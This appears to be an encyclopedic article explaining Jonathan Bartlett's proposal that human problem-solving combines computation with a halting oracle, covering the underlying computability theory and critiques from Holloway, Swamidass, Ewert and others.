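# Jonathan Bartlett's Turing-oracle model of human problem-solving

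## The paper and the computability theory it relies on

Jonathan Bartlett, a software developer and writer, published the book chapter "Using Turing Oracles in Cognitive Models of Problem-Solving" in 2014. It proposes that people solve problems partly by following rules step by step, as a computer does, and partly with the help of an oracle, a source of answers that no step-by-step procedure can produce. Eric Holloway, a computer engineer who has written with Bartlett, wrote in Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (2018) that Bartlett models the mind as a halting oracle, which can tell, for any computer program, whether it will ever stop. These terms come from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a computer can solve in principle.

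### Where the chapter came from

Bartlett came to the subject from programming. In *Jonathan Bartlett on the Growing Evidence of Designed Mutations* (2026), an interview on the intelligent design podcast ID the Future, he recalls that his first book taught assembly language, the language closest to the hardware, because he thought too few computer science graduates knew how a computer works. Illnesses in his family later led him to biology and genetics, and then to intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than undirected evolution does. He says his academic work largely consists of checking whether proposed explanations rely on information whose source they don't explain. He is a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which is part of the Discovery Institute, the main American organisation promoting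 intelligent design, according to ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026). The centre also produces Mind Matters, where Holloway's summary appeared.

Bartlett's chapter grew out of "Engineering and Metaphysics 2012", a conference that Oral Roberts University, a Christian university in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and the Blyth Institute, Bartlett's own research organisation, planned for 15 and 16 June 2012. According to Mitchell (2012), in *ORU Engineering Department hosts Engineering and Metaphysics 2012 Conference in June*, the organisers wanted to explore how "non-reductionistic" views of humanity affect engineering, and whether engineering could shed light on metaphysical questions. Blyth Institute Press published the proceedings two years later as *Engineering and the Ultimate*. Bartlett edited the volume with Mark Hall and Halsmer, an engineering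 professor at Oral Roberts who was its dean of science and engineering at the time of the conference. Bartlett's chapter fills pages 99 to 122 (Bartlett and Holloway, 2016, notes to *Nienaturalistyczne metodologie we współczesnej praktyce*). His shorter chapter on using the halting problem to measure software complexity follows it.

Bartlett co-edited the book, and his own institute's press published it. Its publication is therefore no sign that specialists in logic or cognitive science accepted the argument, which has to be judged on its merits. The mathematics the argument relies on, however, is standard, and most of it dates from the 1930s.

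### Turing machines

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. The philosopher Jack Copeland explains how it works in *The Broad Conception of Computation*. A paper tape runs through a head, and each square of the tape holds one symbol, say 0 or 1. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states, which serve as a small second memory. It can read the symbol under the head, write a new one, move the tape one square left or right, change state, and halt. A program is a finite list of instructions of the form "if the machine is in state *n* and the head is over symbol *x*, then write *y*, go into state *m*, and move left, move right or halt."

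Turing gave the machine an endless tape and unlimited time because he wanted to find tasks that it could not do even then. The machine is simple, but it can compute anything that a supercomputer can. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can simulate any other machine by reading that machine's program from its own tape. Programs are therefore a kind of data that other programs can take as input.

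A task is computable if some Turing machine can carry it out. The Church–Turing thesis connects this precise notion with the looser idea of a mechanical method, a set of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper and no insight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the thesis is that Turing machines can compute every function whose values a person can find by such a method.

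A counting argument shows that there is much Turing machines cannot do. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle list all programs, one after another. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include every real number. There are therefore more real numbers than programs, and most real numbers have decimal expansions that no Turing machine can print. This argument doesn't give an example of an interesting task that machines cannot do, but the halting problem is one.

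### The halting problem

Some programs finish and some run for ever. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. It is undecidable, which means that no Turing machine answers it correctly in every case. The proof is short enough to fit on a slide in a University of Washington programming course, and it works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program H that decides halting. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes, and it always answers correctly, either "halts" or "runs for ever".
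2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first calls H to find out what P would do with its own text as input. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D will halt, D loops, and H was wrong. If H answers that D will run for ever, D stops, and H was wrong again.

H therefore fails on at least one case, contrary to what step 1 supposed, and no such program can exist.

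For example, H might run the program it is examining for a million steps and answer "runs for ever" if the program has not stopped by then. When D runs on itself, it calls H. H starts to simulate D running on itself, which involves calling H again. The simulation cannot finish within a million steps, so H answers "runs for ever". D receives that answer and stops, so the answer is wrong.

The proof shows that for every candidate H, there is some program that H gets wrong. There is no single program that every candidate gets wrong, because any given program on a given input either halts or doesn't, so one of two trivial machines, one that always prints "halts" and one that always prints "runs for ever", is right about it. Undecidability is a property of the whole infinite family of questions. A person who settles one very hard case has not yet done anything that a Turing machine cannot do,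 and any argument from human problem-solving to oracles has to account for that.

Many questions in mathematics can be restated as questions about whether a program halts, so the halting problem matters beyond software. For example, Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5 and 20 is 7 + 13. A program can test this by starting at 4 and trying every pair of smaller primes. If some pair adds up to 4, the program moves on to 6, then to 8, and so on. If it reaches an even number for which no pair works, it stops. Each check is finite, but the whole program halts if Goldbach's conjecture is false and runs for ever if it is true. Anyone who could say whether the program halts would therefore know whether Goldbach was right. The same method works for any claim that every whole number has some property, provided that a computer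 can check the property one number at a time.

Running the program settles the question only if it halts, in which case the number at which it stopped is a counterexample. Even after a century of running, the next number might break the rule, so running the program can never confirm that it doesn't halt.

People often know that a program will never stop, because they can prove it. A program can look for proofs too. A formal system consists of axioms (statements taken as given) and rules for deriving other statements from them, and a computer can generate every proof in the system one after another. If the system proved only truths, and contained a proof for every program that runs for ever, a computer could decide whether any given program halts. It would run the program while searching for a proof that it never halts, and eventually either the program would stop or the proof would appear.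 Since no computer can decide halting for every program, any formal system that proves only truths must leave some truths of the form "this program never halts" unproved. Proving those requires further axioms, and a fixed program working from the old ones has no general way to find them all. This is why Bartlett's model is concerned with axioms.

### Oracle machines

Turing approached the same gap through logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In his doctoral thesis, written at Princeton under Church and published in 1939, Turing studied what happens when such statements are repeatedly added as axioms to make stronger systems. Calculemus' *Alan Turing* connects this work with what the mind does when it is not following a rule, as when a mathematician sees that one of Gödel's unprovable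 statements is true. Turing's attempt to get round Gödel's theorem reached no definite conclusion, but he introduced the oracle in the course of it.

An oracle machine is a Turing machine with an extra basic operation. Copeland describes how it works in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* (1998). The machine writes a question on its tape, marks where the question begins and ends, and enters a special "call" state. The oracle then puts the machine into one of two other states, one for 1 (yes) and one for 0 (no), and the program continues from there. The machine is otherwise an ordinary Turing machine with a finite program. If the oracle answers halting questions, a single call with the Goldbach program is enough to determine whether the conjecture is true.

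Turing did not explain how the oracle works, saying only that it "cannot be a machine". *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, quotes these words from Wikipedia. A halting oracle cannot be a Turing machine because it could then be combined with the machine that consults it to form a single Turing machine that decides halting, which Turing had already proved impossible.

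Wolfram Science's *Oracles [for universal systems]* notes that a halting oracle for one universal machine is enough, since one can translate a question about any other machine into a question about that one. Such an oracle is always right about ordinary Turing machines, but no machine that uses it can decide halting for all machines that use it. Suppose one could, and build D from it exactly as before. D now uses the oracle too, so the first machine has to predict D's behaviour, and running D on itself produces the same contradiction.

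One example is the question of whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. For each number *n*, an oracle machine can query its oracle on whether a search for such a pair above *n* would ever halt. A machine that does this for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first "no", halts only if there are finitely many pairs. Knowing whether this machine halts would therefore answer the original question, but the oracle only covers machines that do not consult it.

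One can imagine a stronger oracle that answers such questions. Copeland calls machines with the ordinary halting oracle first-order and machines with the stronger one second-order, and the hierarchy continues upwards without end. Logicians also showed in the 1950s that some problems are too hard for any Turing machine but easier than the halting problem. A halting oracle can solve these problems, but an oracle for them can't solve the halting problem. Nobody seriously supposes that people can answer every halting question, so these intermediate problems became important when Holloway defended Bartlett's model.

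### Copeland's suggestion

Turing used oracles to sort mathematical problems by difficulty, which did not require that oracles could exist. Copeland asked whether the brain might be an oracle machine. He observed that philosophers had mostly chosen among three views. The first is that the brain is a computer equivalent to some Turing machine. The second, which John Searle held, is that the brain is no more a computer than a hurricane is, but a Turing machine could simulate it perfectly. The third, which the physicist Roger Penrose defended, is that no computing machine can simulate all of human thought. These views leave out the possibility that the brain computes, in the full sense of following a finite program on discrete symbols, but can do something no Turing machine can because one of its basic operations is uncomputable. Copeland added a variant in which the brain is not an oracle machine,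 though only an oracle machine could simulate it.

Copeland argued that people had overlooked this because they misread the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote with pencil and paper. It does not cover what a brain can do, because a clerk might be unable to carry out some of the brain's basic operations by hand. Searle and others had inferred from the thesis that a Turing machine can simulate the brain, and Copeland called that inference the Church–Turing fallacy.

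The logical point seems right but modest. Copeland argued that nothing then known ruled out a brain of this kind and that the question is empirical, but he offered no evidence that any brain actually contains an uncomputable operation. Oracles also won't satisfy everyone who doubts that the mind is a Turing machine. Penrose had argued from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that mathematicians do not work by any Turing-machine procedure they could know to be sound. He acknowledged that the same argument applies almost unchanged to first-order oracle machines, then to second-order ones, and so on. Anyone who argues for an oracle from the limits of Turing machines therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't also count against oracle machines.

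Others objected to the use of Turing's name. In *Machines and Oracles*, Andrew Hodges wrote that he read "with amazement" a 1999 *Scientific American* article in which Copeland and Diane Proudfoot presented Turing's "forgotten ideas" to a wide public. In the mailing-list message that quotes Turing's remark, Copeland is accused of doing the theory a disservice. These objections are partly about the historical question of whether Turing ever meant the oracle as a part that someone might build. Penrose (2016), in *On Attempting to Model the Mathematical Mind*, is more willing to read the 1939 paper as containing possible ingredients for a model of mathematical understanding.

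Bartlett took up Copeland's idea of a mind that runs a program and consults an oracle, but the two differ over what the oracle might be. Copeland left open the possibility that it is a physical process, which engineers might even learn to harness. Holloway defines a halting oracle as "a non-mechanical entity", and Bartlett and Holloway later cited the chapter for the claim that no naturalistic account can explain how people create new axioms.

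## How the model works

### The view Bartlett rejects

Whether an oracle in the mind would be a problem for naturalism depends on what "natural" means. Bartlett traces how the meaning has changed in *Filozoficzne wady naturalizmu metodologicznego i perspektywy na przyszłość* (2017), an essay against restricting science to natural causes. In the seventeenth century, a natural explanation had to involve particles pushing on one another by contact. Leibniz called Newton's gravity supernatural because it acts at a distance. By the nineteenth century, gravity was accepted as natural, and nature meant a closed system in which the present determines the whole future. Quantum mechanics then undermined that view. A more recent definition counts anything with organised, interacting parts as a mechanism, and Bartlett objects that research on ghosts would qualify.

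Bartlett finds more structure in what he calls computationalism (p. 72). This view holds that the limits of nature are the limits of computation, so a natural phenomenon is one that a device like a Turing machine can compute. He gives two examples of principles built on this idea and refers readers to the 2014 chapter for a critique.

One idea that Bartlett's argument disputes is the Principle of Computational Equivalence, from Stephen Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. Wolfram studied very simple rules, such as rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. At least one such rule can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Wolfram generalised from cases like this to the claim that almost every process that is not obviously simple, in nature or in a computer, performs computations of equivalent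 sophistication. According to the principle, no natural process can compute more than a universal Turing machine, and most complicated processes can compute as much as one. Bartlett's argument requires only the first of these claims to be false.

The other is the Tractable Cognition Thesis, which the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij examined in a 2008 paper of that name. It holds that, because brains have limited time and memory, a correct theory of a mental ability must describe something that is not only computable but that a limited computer could do reasonably fast. Computer scientists often take "reasonably fast" to mean polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With 50 items, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 2,500, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a quadrillion.

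Holloway adopts this reading in *An Alternative to the Tractable Cognition Thesis* (Mind Matters, 2021), but van Rooij argued that it is too strict. She preferred a version that lets the number of steps grow very quickly with some feature of the problem, as long as that feature stays small in practice. For example, a method that takes 2ᵏ × *n* steps, where *k* is that feature and *n* is the size of the problem, needs only 1,600 steps when *k* is 5 and *n* is 50. In *Tractability and the computational mind*, Szymanik and Verbrugge describe several cases in which the polynomial version fails but the more permissive one holds.

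A mind with a halting oracle would violate both Wolfram's principle and van Rooij's thesis, but a mind that violated them would not necessarily need an oracle. If people turned out to solve problems that no fast algorithm can solve, a slow algorithm might still solve them. Holloway tries to close this gap with route planning and scheduling, where people handle particular cases even though nobody knows a fast general method. People may use a different fast method for each kind of case, but then something has to find those methods, and Holloway points out that discovering new algorithms is an undecidable problem. That is true in general, but people find algorithms for only some problems, and a program can do that too.

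### What the computer does and what the oracle does

In place of a purely computational mind, Bartlett's chapter proposes a hybrid. The mind may "have access to an oracle which is more powerful than finitary computational systems" (p. 113), meaning systems that work through definite steps from a finite set of rules. He describes the division of labour in Mind Matters' *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind* (2019), which cites the chapter. Computers derive theorems and people supply axioms. Put as a procedure, the model works like this:

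1. The computational part applies its rules to the axioms it already has.
2. If the problem yields, no oracle is needed. If the existing axioms don't settle it, the mind turns to the oracle.
3. The oracle supplies a further truth, which the mind takes as a new axiom.
4. The computational part goes back to work with the larger set of axioms.

Bartlett writes that a grasp of infinity lets people "pull in axioms when they are needed". In his example, a programmer writes software that recognises certain traits of programs that halt, or of programs that don't. If a program has none of those traits, the software can only run it and wait, so the programmer has to add what Bartlett calls axioms.

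Turing's oracles answer yes or no, while step 3 requires a statement. One kind of answer is easy to turn into a statement. If the oracle answers that a program never halts, "this program never halts" can become an axiom.

In the Mind Matters article that introduced the model as a halting oracle, Holloway shows another use for the oracle's answers. Someone who wants new software without having to invent it describes the result and has a computer try every possible program until one fits. Many programs run forever, so the computer has to take turns among them, which is very slow. An oracle could remove the programs that never halt, but this would save only some of the work, because an enormous number of programs halt without doing anything useful. With a full halting oracle, the computer can instead use the oracle to determine whether a search restricted to programs beginning with 0 would ever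 succeed. The answer determines the first digit, and the computer repeats the process for each later digit. Finding a 1,000-bit program this way would take roughly a thousand queries, while blind search might need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. The method works only if a computer can check whether a program meets the description.

The chapter's conclusion about the "physical" (p. 118) depends on defining the physical as the computable, a definition Bartlett attacks in the 2017 essay. Under that definition, a mind that consults the model's oracle is not wholly physical, whatever it is made of. Someone who agrees with Copeland that a physical process might be uncomputable could accept the whole model and reject the definition.

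### The argument from new axioms

Bartlett's main reason for thinking that people need an oracle is that they come up with new axioms. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A fixed formal system derives only what follows from its axioms. It cannot derive a statement that is independent of them, meaning one that they neither prove nor disprove.
2. People add independent statements to their mathematics and go on to use them.
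3. People are therefore not fixed formal systems.
4. A computer running a fixed program is equivalent to a fixed formal system, so people are not computers of that kind.

Bartlett and Holloway credit the point to both the 2014 chapter and Douglas Robertson, who published "Algorithmic Information Theory, Free Will, and the Turing Test" in *Complexity* in 1999. Robertson claimed that an examiner could unmask a computer posing as a person by asking it for a new axiom. He treated creating axioms and exercising free will as two aspects of the ability to create information. A 2020 Mind Matters article likewise states that nothing in mathematics, science or technology can create information, while the human mind is "fundamentally creative".

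In support of the model, Bartlett notes in Mind Matters that researchers often find deeper axioms from which the old ones follow as theorems. He asks whether this could end in a "super-axiom" that yields everything, and answers that it could not, because the halting problem is undecidable. His conclusion is correct for the truths of arithmetic.

Bartlett also guesses that computers break down when dealing with infinity. He challenges the reader to imagine a program establishing that the natural numbers are well ordered, meaning that every non-empty set of them has a smallest member. The program may not use any other principle of second-order logic, which can make claims about all sets or properties of things as well as about the things themselves. But a person can't meet this challenge either. Mathematicians prove well-ordering from the principle of induction (if 0 has a property, and n +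 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it), or induction from well-ordering. They have to assume one or the other, and a program that starts from the same assumption can carry out the same proof.

A halting oracle could supply only some of the axioms Bartlett describes. Some are truths about a system that cannot be derived from its rules, and "this program never halts" can be one of them. Others set the system's rules, as in his example of non-Euclidean geometry, which replaces one of Euclid's axioms with another. No fact about halting programs makes Euclid's axiom true or false. Mathematicians study geometries with and without it, and a program can negate an axiom and derive the consequences as readily as a person can.

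Bartlett and Holloway use the word "axiom" more loosely still when they turn to economics. They borrow the investor Peter Thiel's idea that large profits come from seeing an important truth that others have missed, and they call such a truth an axiom. A business idea of this sort isn't a statement in a formal system, so Gödel's theorem has no direct bearing on whether a computer could find it.

### Chaitin's bound

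Robertson's claim about information draws on the work of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974), Chaitin measured how much a set of axioms can prove by counting the bits needed to state them. The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

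A formal system's complexity can be measured the same way, as the length of the program that generates its theorems, according to an essay in Inference. By Chaitin's bound, there is a constant *c* such that no system of *N* bits that proves only truths can prove that any particular string has complexity greater than *N* + *c*.

Suppose a formal system specified by *N* bits could prove that some particular string has complexity greater than *N* + *c*. A program could contain those *N* bits, generate the system's theorems until it finds one of this form, print the string in that theorem, and stop. The program consists of the *N* bits and a fixed amount of search code, so if *c* is larger than the search code, the program is shorter than *N* + *c* bits. If the theorem were true, no program that short could print the string, so the system has proved a falsehood.

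Almost all long strings are nevertheless complex, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. For example, a record of 100,000 coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 11,000, but a system of 10,000 bits with *c* equal to 1,000 can't prove that it does.

Coin tosses add information in exactly Chaitin's sense, yet nobody thinks a coin has insight. This is a problem for one natural reading, in which a system can't produce more information than someone put in, so people who extend mathematics must be adding information from somewhere. A computer attached to a coin could even add "this string has complexity above 11,000" as a new axiom, and the axiom would almost certainly be true. The number of bits is also a poor guide to mathematical power, since one short axiom can settle questions that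 thousands of random bits would leave open.

### Can a program supply its own axioms?

A very short program can print every possible axiom by listing all the statements in its language in order of length. It will eventually reach any axiom that a person has ever proposed, but picking out the true ones requires additional information.

A program can try candidates and discard any that lead to a contradiction, but some false axioms never lead to one. A program can also correct its earlier answers. *Incompleteness for stably sound Turing machines* (2020) studies machines whose statements need only be right in the long run, as a model of how reliable people actually are. Such a machine can decide halting in a weak sense. It first outputs "never halts", then runs the given program and changes its answer if the program stops. Its final answer is always correct, although an observer may never know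 that it is final. However, the paper proves that no computable machine that is reliable in this sense can eventually settle every statement of arithmetic.

People often propose axioms without knowing whether they are true. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published a system with an axiom that seemed to be a plain law of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell found that it led to a contradiction. In the lecture *Number and Randomness*, Chaitin warns that a mathematician who has spent a week failing to prove a conjecture has no right to declare it unprovable and add it as an axiom. The argument for an oracle requires that people reliably recognise truths their existing methods can't reach, and examples of people inventing axioms don't establish that they do.

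Step 4 of the argument also compares a closed program with a person who has eyes, teachers and a library. A program that takes in data is not confined to the information it started with, so a fair comparison would let both the program and the person learn from outside, or neither.

Bartlett considers the possibility that people have a fixed stock of hidden axioms and are only getting better at expressing them. He replies that the stock would eventually run out, ending science and mathematics, and he takes history as evidence that people will keep finding axioms. But a fixed stock need not run out, because finitely many axioms can have infinitely many consequences, and some of these may look like new axioms to people who have never written down their assumptions. History can't settle the matter either, because mathematicians have produced only finitely many axioms so far, and for any finite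 list there is a Turing machine that prints it.

### An example with dominoes

The following illustrative puzzle is not Bartlett's. A square board has an even number of squares along each side and is missing two opposite corners. Can dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining squares? A program could try every arrangement on a 2 × 2 board, then 4 × 4, then 6 × 6, and so on, stopping when it finds a covering.

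It never stops, and colouring the squares like a chessboard shows why. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them from an 8 × 8 board leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so dominoes can only cover an area with equal numbers of both. The same reasoning works for every even size.

The colouring proof that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed needs no new axiom, although it looks like an example of the model. The computational part could check larger and larger boards forever, while the idea of colouring settles infinitely many cases at once. But the proof uses only ordinary arithmetic. It assigns +1 to each square of the removed corners' colour and −1 to each square of the other colour. The full board adds up to 0, so the board without those corners adds up to −2. Each domino covers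 a total of 0, so any number of dominoes also covers a total of 0. A formal proof can start from the usual axioms and define the numbers on the squares as it goes.

A computer can therefore find the domino proof by the kind of exhaustive proof search that *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes. The proof has a finite length, so the search eventually reaches it. If the proof took 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, there would be about 10²⁹⁵⁴ texts of that length to try, too many for any real computer. People see the answer in minutes, and how they search so well needs explaining, but the explanation doesn't require an oracle because the answer was computable all along.

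A result about Goodstein sequences comes closer to what Bartlett needs. A Goodstein sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written that way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Most starting numbers produce values that grow enormous, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence eventually reaches 0. A program that computes the sequence until it reaches 0 therefore halts for every starting number. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can't prove this. The proof needs a stronger principle about infinite orderings, so people did go beyond a formal system to answer a question about halting. But that principle follows from the usual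 axioms of set theory, so a program that searches proofs in set theory would also find Goodstein's theorem. The example leaves open how people came to trust set theory, and whether that took more than experience and trial and error.

### Measuring the complexity of software

Bartlett's companion chapter (pp. 123–130) applies the halting problem to practical programming. Some citations give its title as "Measuring Software Complexity Using the Halting Problem", and others have "Calculating" instead of "Measuring". Common measures of complexity count a program's lines or branch points. Bartlett instead judges a program's complexity by how hard it is to show that the program halts.

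The account of axioms in Mind Matters suggests counting the facts that a person has to add before a mechanical checker can confirm that the program finishes. A program that counts down from any whole number to 0 needs one added fact, which is that the number shrinks each time and can't fall below 0. A program for Goodstein sequences is also only a few lines long, but it needs a principle that can't be proved in Peano arithmetic, so it would score far higher. In the model, each added fact is a call to the oracle, and the score measures how much non-mechanical help the programmer had to give.

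This measure is informative for programs that must finish on every input, as most useful software must. It adds little for a program running on a single given input, because if the program halts, running it proves that it halts without any added facts. No program could calculate the measure correctly in every case, because even whether the existing axioms are enough is undecidable. Programmers could still estimate it, and the estimate would mean the same whether the added facts came from an oracle or from ordinary ingenuity. For example, the fact about counting down follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic, so a proof search could supply it.

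## How others extended and disputed the model

In a 2018 Mind Matters article, Holloway responds to what he calls a common objection to Bartlett's model, that people can't tell whether a loop will ever stop when the answer depends on an unsolved mathematical problem, while a halting oracle could. He weakens the claim, suggesting that people are partial halting oracles, which can answer more halting questions than an algorithm could, but not all of them.

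### The partial halting oracle

To show that the idea is coherent, Holloway starts with the set of problems a full halting oracle can solve. This set is infinite, and no Turing machine answers every problem in it correctly. Removing one problem leaves a set that is still infinite and undecidable, and Holloway adds that the same can be true after removing infinitely many.

Removing one problem from the oracle doesn't weaken it. If it no longer answers whether program 17 halts, a programmer can store the missing answer, "halts" or "runs for ever", in a program that consults the oracle about everything else. The programmer might not know which answer is right, but computability requires only that the correct program exists. The same repair works for any finite number of missing answers.

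Removing infinitely many problems can leave the oracle just as strong or make it useless, depending on which problems are removed. An oracle that covers only programs of even length keeps its full power, because anyone can add a meaningless symbol to an odd-length program before asking about it. An oracle that covers only programs with no way of repeating an instruction is useless, because all of those programs halt and a simple checker can recognise them. Holloway overlooks such cases in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?* (2019), where he pictures the oracle as an infinite table of programs and their halting status and writes that one can subtract even infinitely many entries "but it remains uncomputable".

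The intermediate problems that logicians found in the 1950s provide partial halting oracles, at least as mathematical objects. The problems come from sets of whole numbers that Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed. A program can list the members of such a set, but no program can tell, for every number, whether it belongs. For each number *n*, one can write a program that generates the list and halts if *n* appears. An oracle that answers halting questions about only these programs fits Holloway's description exactly, so his concept is sound.

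Settling infinitely many halting questions wouldn't show that people have such an oracle, because ordinary programs, such as the checker for programs without repetition, do this too. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, calls computability "a logical or mathematical notion", and a list of impressive human solutions can't establish a claim of that kind. To show that people have an oracle, someone would have to define the set of questions that people can settle, and then prove that no algorithm gives the same answers. Even the definition is difficult, because it would have to state how long people may think, whether they may use computers, and what counts as their answer when they disagree.

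Penrose had already introduced a "cautious oracle" as a more human version of Turing's, but he argued that even this does not capture everything human understanding can do. MERLOT's online catalogue entry *The Problem of Modelling the Mathematical Mind* gives the abstract of his lecture at a 2012 conference in Manchester for Turing's centenary.

### What an oracle adds to a search

Holloway gives the example of a computer that tries every possible program until one fits. He concludes that adding even a partial oracle could speed up computation, perhaps dramatically, and that an observer could infer from the results that an oracle was involved, if that was the best explanation.

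Without an oracle, the computer has to interleave the programs. In round 1 it runs the first program for one step, in round 2 the first two programs for two steps each, in round 3 the first three for three steps each, and so on. If the right program is number 1,000 and needs 5,000 steps, it finishes in round 5,000, after about 42 billion steps. Programs that run forever use up time, but they don't keep the computer from reaching the right one.

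An oracle that identified some of the programs that never halt could save a lot of time. The computer would still have to interleave the rest, because some small programs run for a very long time before they halt. Computer scientists call the longest-running ones busy beavers. The busy beaver among Turing machines with five states and two symbols halts after 47,176,870 steps when it starts on a blank tape. As the number of states increases, the record grows faster than any computable function.

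Holloway's second conclusion is weaker, because a search can be fast for other reasons, such as trying the most likely programs first. Programmers do something like this when they start from working code and familiar methods, and explaining why this is faster than trying every program in order doesn't require an oracle.

### Two disputes about whether people could be oracles

Some weeks before the article appeared, Holloway had defended the stronger claim that intelligence must be a halting oracle. He made the case in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, a thread on Peaceful Science, a forum founded by the computational biologist S. Joshua Swamidass. He defined intelligence as something that can create complex specified information, the intelligent design movement's term for patterns that are improbable and fit an independent description. His argument combined this definition with a theorem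 by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, by which, as Holloway explains it, no mixture of computation and chance can be expected to increase the information two objects share.

When asked for evidence, Holloway replied that he was "just arguing by definition". Levin's theorem doesn't provide that evidence, because a computer can take in outside information, as people do, without violating the theorem. Holloway also pointed out that programmers write a lot of code that reliably halts, while nobody can write a program that does the same job. The reply was that programmers often fail, and that software can also judge halting imperfectly.

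Swamidass (2018) argued that halting oracles are logically impossible, relying on the standard proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Holloway objected that this proof rules out only a Turing machine that decides halting. In another thread, *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, a participant likewise told Swamidass that people can reason consistently about oracles, as Turing and Copeland had done. Holloway was right on this point. If an oracle decides halting, the program in the proof consults that oracle, and a halting oracle only has to answer questions about programs that don't consult an oracle.

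Another example in the first thread is more effective against the claim that people are full halting oracles. A satisfiability problem asks whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. One can write a program that halts only if a very large formula can't be made true, and no person could say whether it halts. A formula with 300 variables allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a Turing machine with unlimited time could check them all, so people fail here because they run out of time on a computable problem. That doesn't count against a partial oracle that answers other questions.

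Holloway returned to the subject in 2021 with *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer’s Halting Problem*, an imaginary conversation published by Mind Matters. He admits that he was once wrong to think he could work out whether any program halts by watching it and thinking hard enough. His sceptic then proposes a program that halts if a particular person concludes that it won't, and runs for ever if that person concludes that it will. Holloway replies that the same trick defeats a machine with access to his infinite table, although that machine is right about every ordinary program. A person's failure on the sceptic's program therefore doesn't show that the person has no oracle.

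The reply works, and Holloway could have made it stronger. To write the trap as an ordinary program, the sceptic would need a program that simulates the person, and the two disagree about whether such a program exists. Still, falling into the trap isn't evidence for an oracle either, because ordinary programs fall into it too.

The dialogue also draws a stronger conclusion than the 2018 article. It argues that an infinite table can't exist in the physical world, so anyone who demonstrably used one would be "interacting with an infinite, non-physical realm". The sceptic agrees only for the sake of argument that people solve the halting problem better than every algorithm, and calls this "a bit of a questionable premise". Even if the premise were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A table is only one way to picture an oracle, and the uncomputable physical process Copeland had in mind would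 produce answers without storing them. A person also asks only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so a finite table could hold all the answers.

### Ewert's algorithmic mind

Winston Ewert, a programmer in the intelligent design movement, also thinks that people can settle only some halting questions, but he takes this as a sign that human problem-solving is an algorithm. He made the case in a chapter of *Minding the Brain*, a 2023 book from the Discovery Institute's press, and explained it in a podcast interview in February 2025. In the transcript of the first part, Mind Matters' *Dr. Winston Ewert*, he limits his model to the kind of thinking that answers questions and leaves out consciousness. He doesn't believe that computation alone could produce the feeling of cold, any more than the quadratic formula could be conscious.

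Ewert argues that almost any such question can be restated as a halting question. For example, to find out whether a conclusion follows from certain premises, one can write a program that tries every possible proof and stops if it finds one that works. The method requires an exact question. Ewert also counts judging whether the sun is likely to rise tomorrow as problem-solving, but that becomes a halting question only once someone has chosen a rule for weighing the evidence.

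He calls people "partial halting detectors", which is almost Holloway's term. He thinks the detector is an algorithm partly because people have limits, as every algorithm does. He gives the example of busy beavers, where people have identified the record-holders among very small programs but struggle as the programs get larger. This fits both his view and Holloway's, since a partial oracle also has gaps.

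Ewert's better argument is that those who think the mind is more than an algorithm usually compare people with the fairly simple algorithms that exist, when they should consider every algorithm that could exist. If a program recognises some kinds of halting behaviour, a programmer can always extend it to recognise another. Something like this happened in 2024, when an online collaboration proved the five-state busy beaver record. The participants wrote programs that each recognised one type of endless behaviour, dealt with the few remaining machines individually, and had a computer check the whole proof. People supplied the ideas, but an algorithm can use an idea once someone has written it down as a rule.

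In the interview, Ewert says he probably disagrees with "many of the other people in that volume", but he doesn't mention Bartlett. He compares himself instead with Penrose, who inferred from a similar argument that the mind is not computational.

The second part of the interview concerns what people can build. ID the Future rebroadcast both parts on 22 August 2026. Ewert's argument runs:

1. Building an intelligent system amounts to building a halting detector.
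2. Checking a detector is itself a halting question, because a program can search for a case that the detector gets wrong and stop if it finds one.
3. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable shows that no detector can be right about every program built from itself. Ewert infers that a detector can only confirm the correctness of a less sophisticated one.
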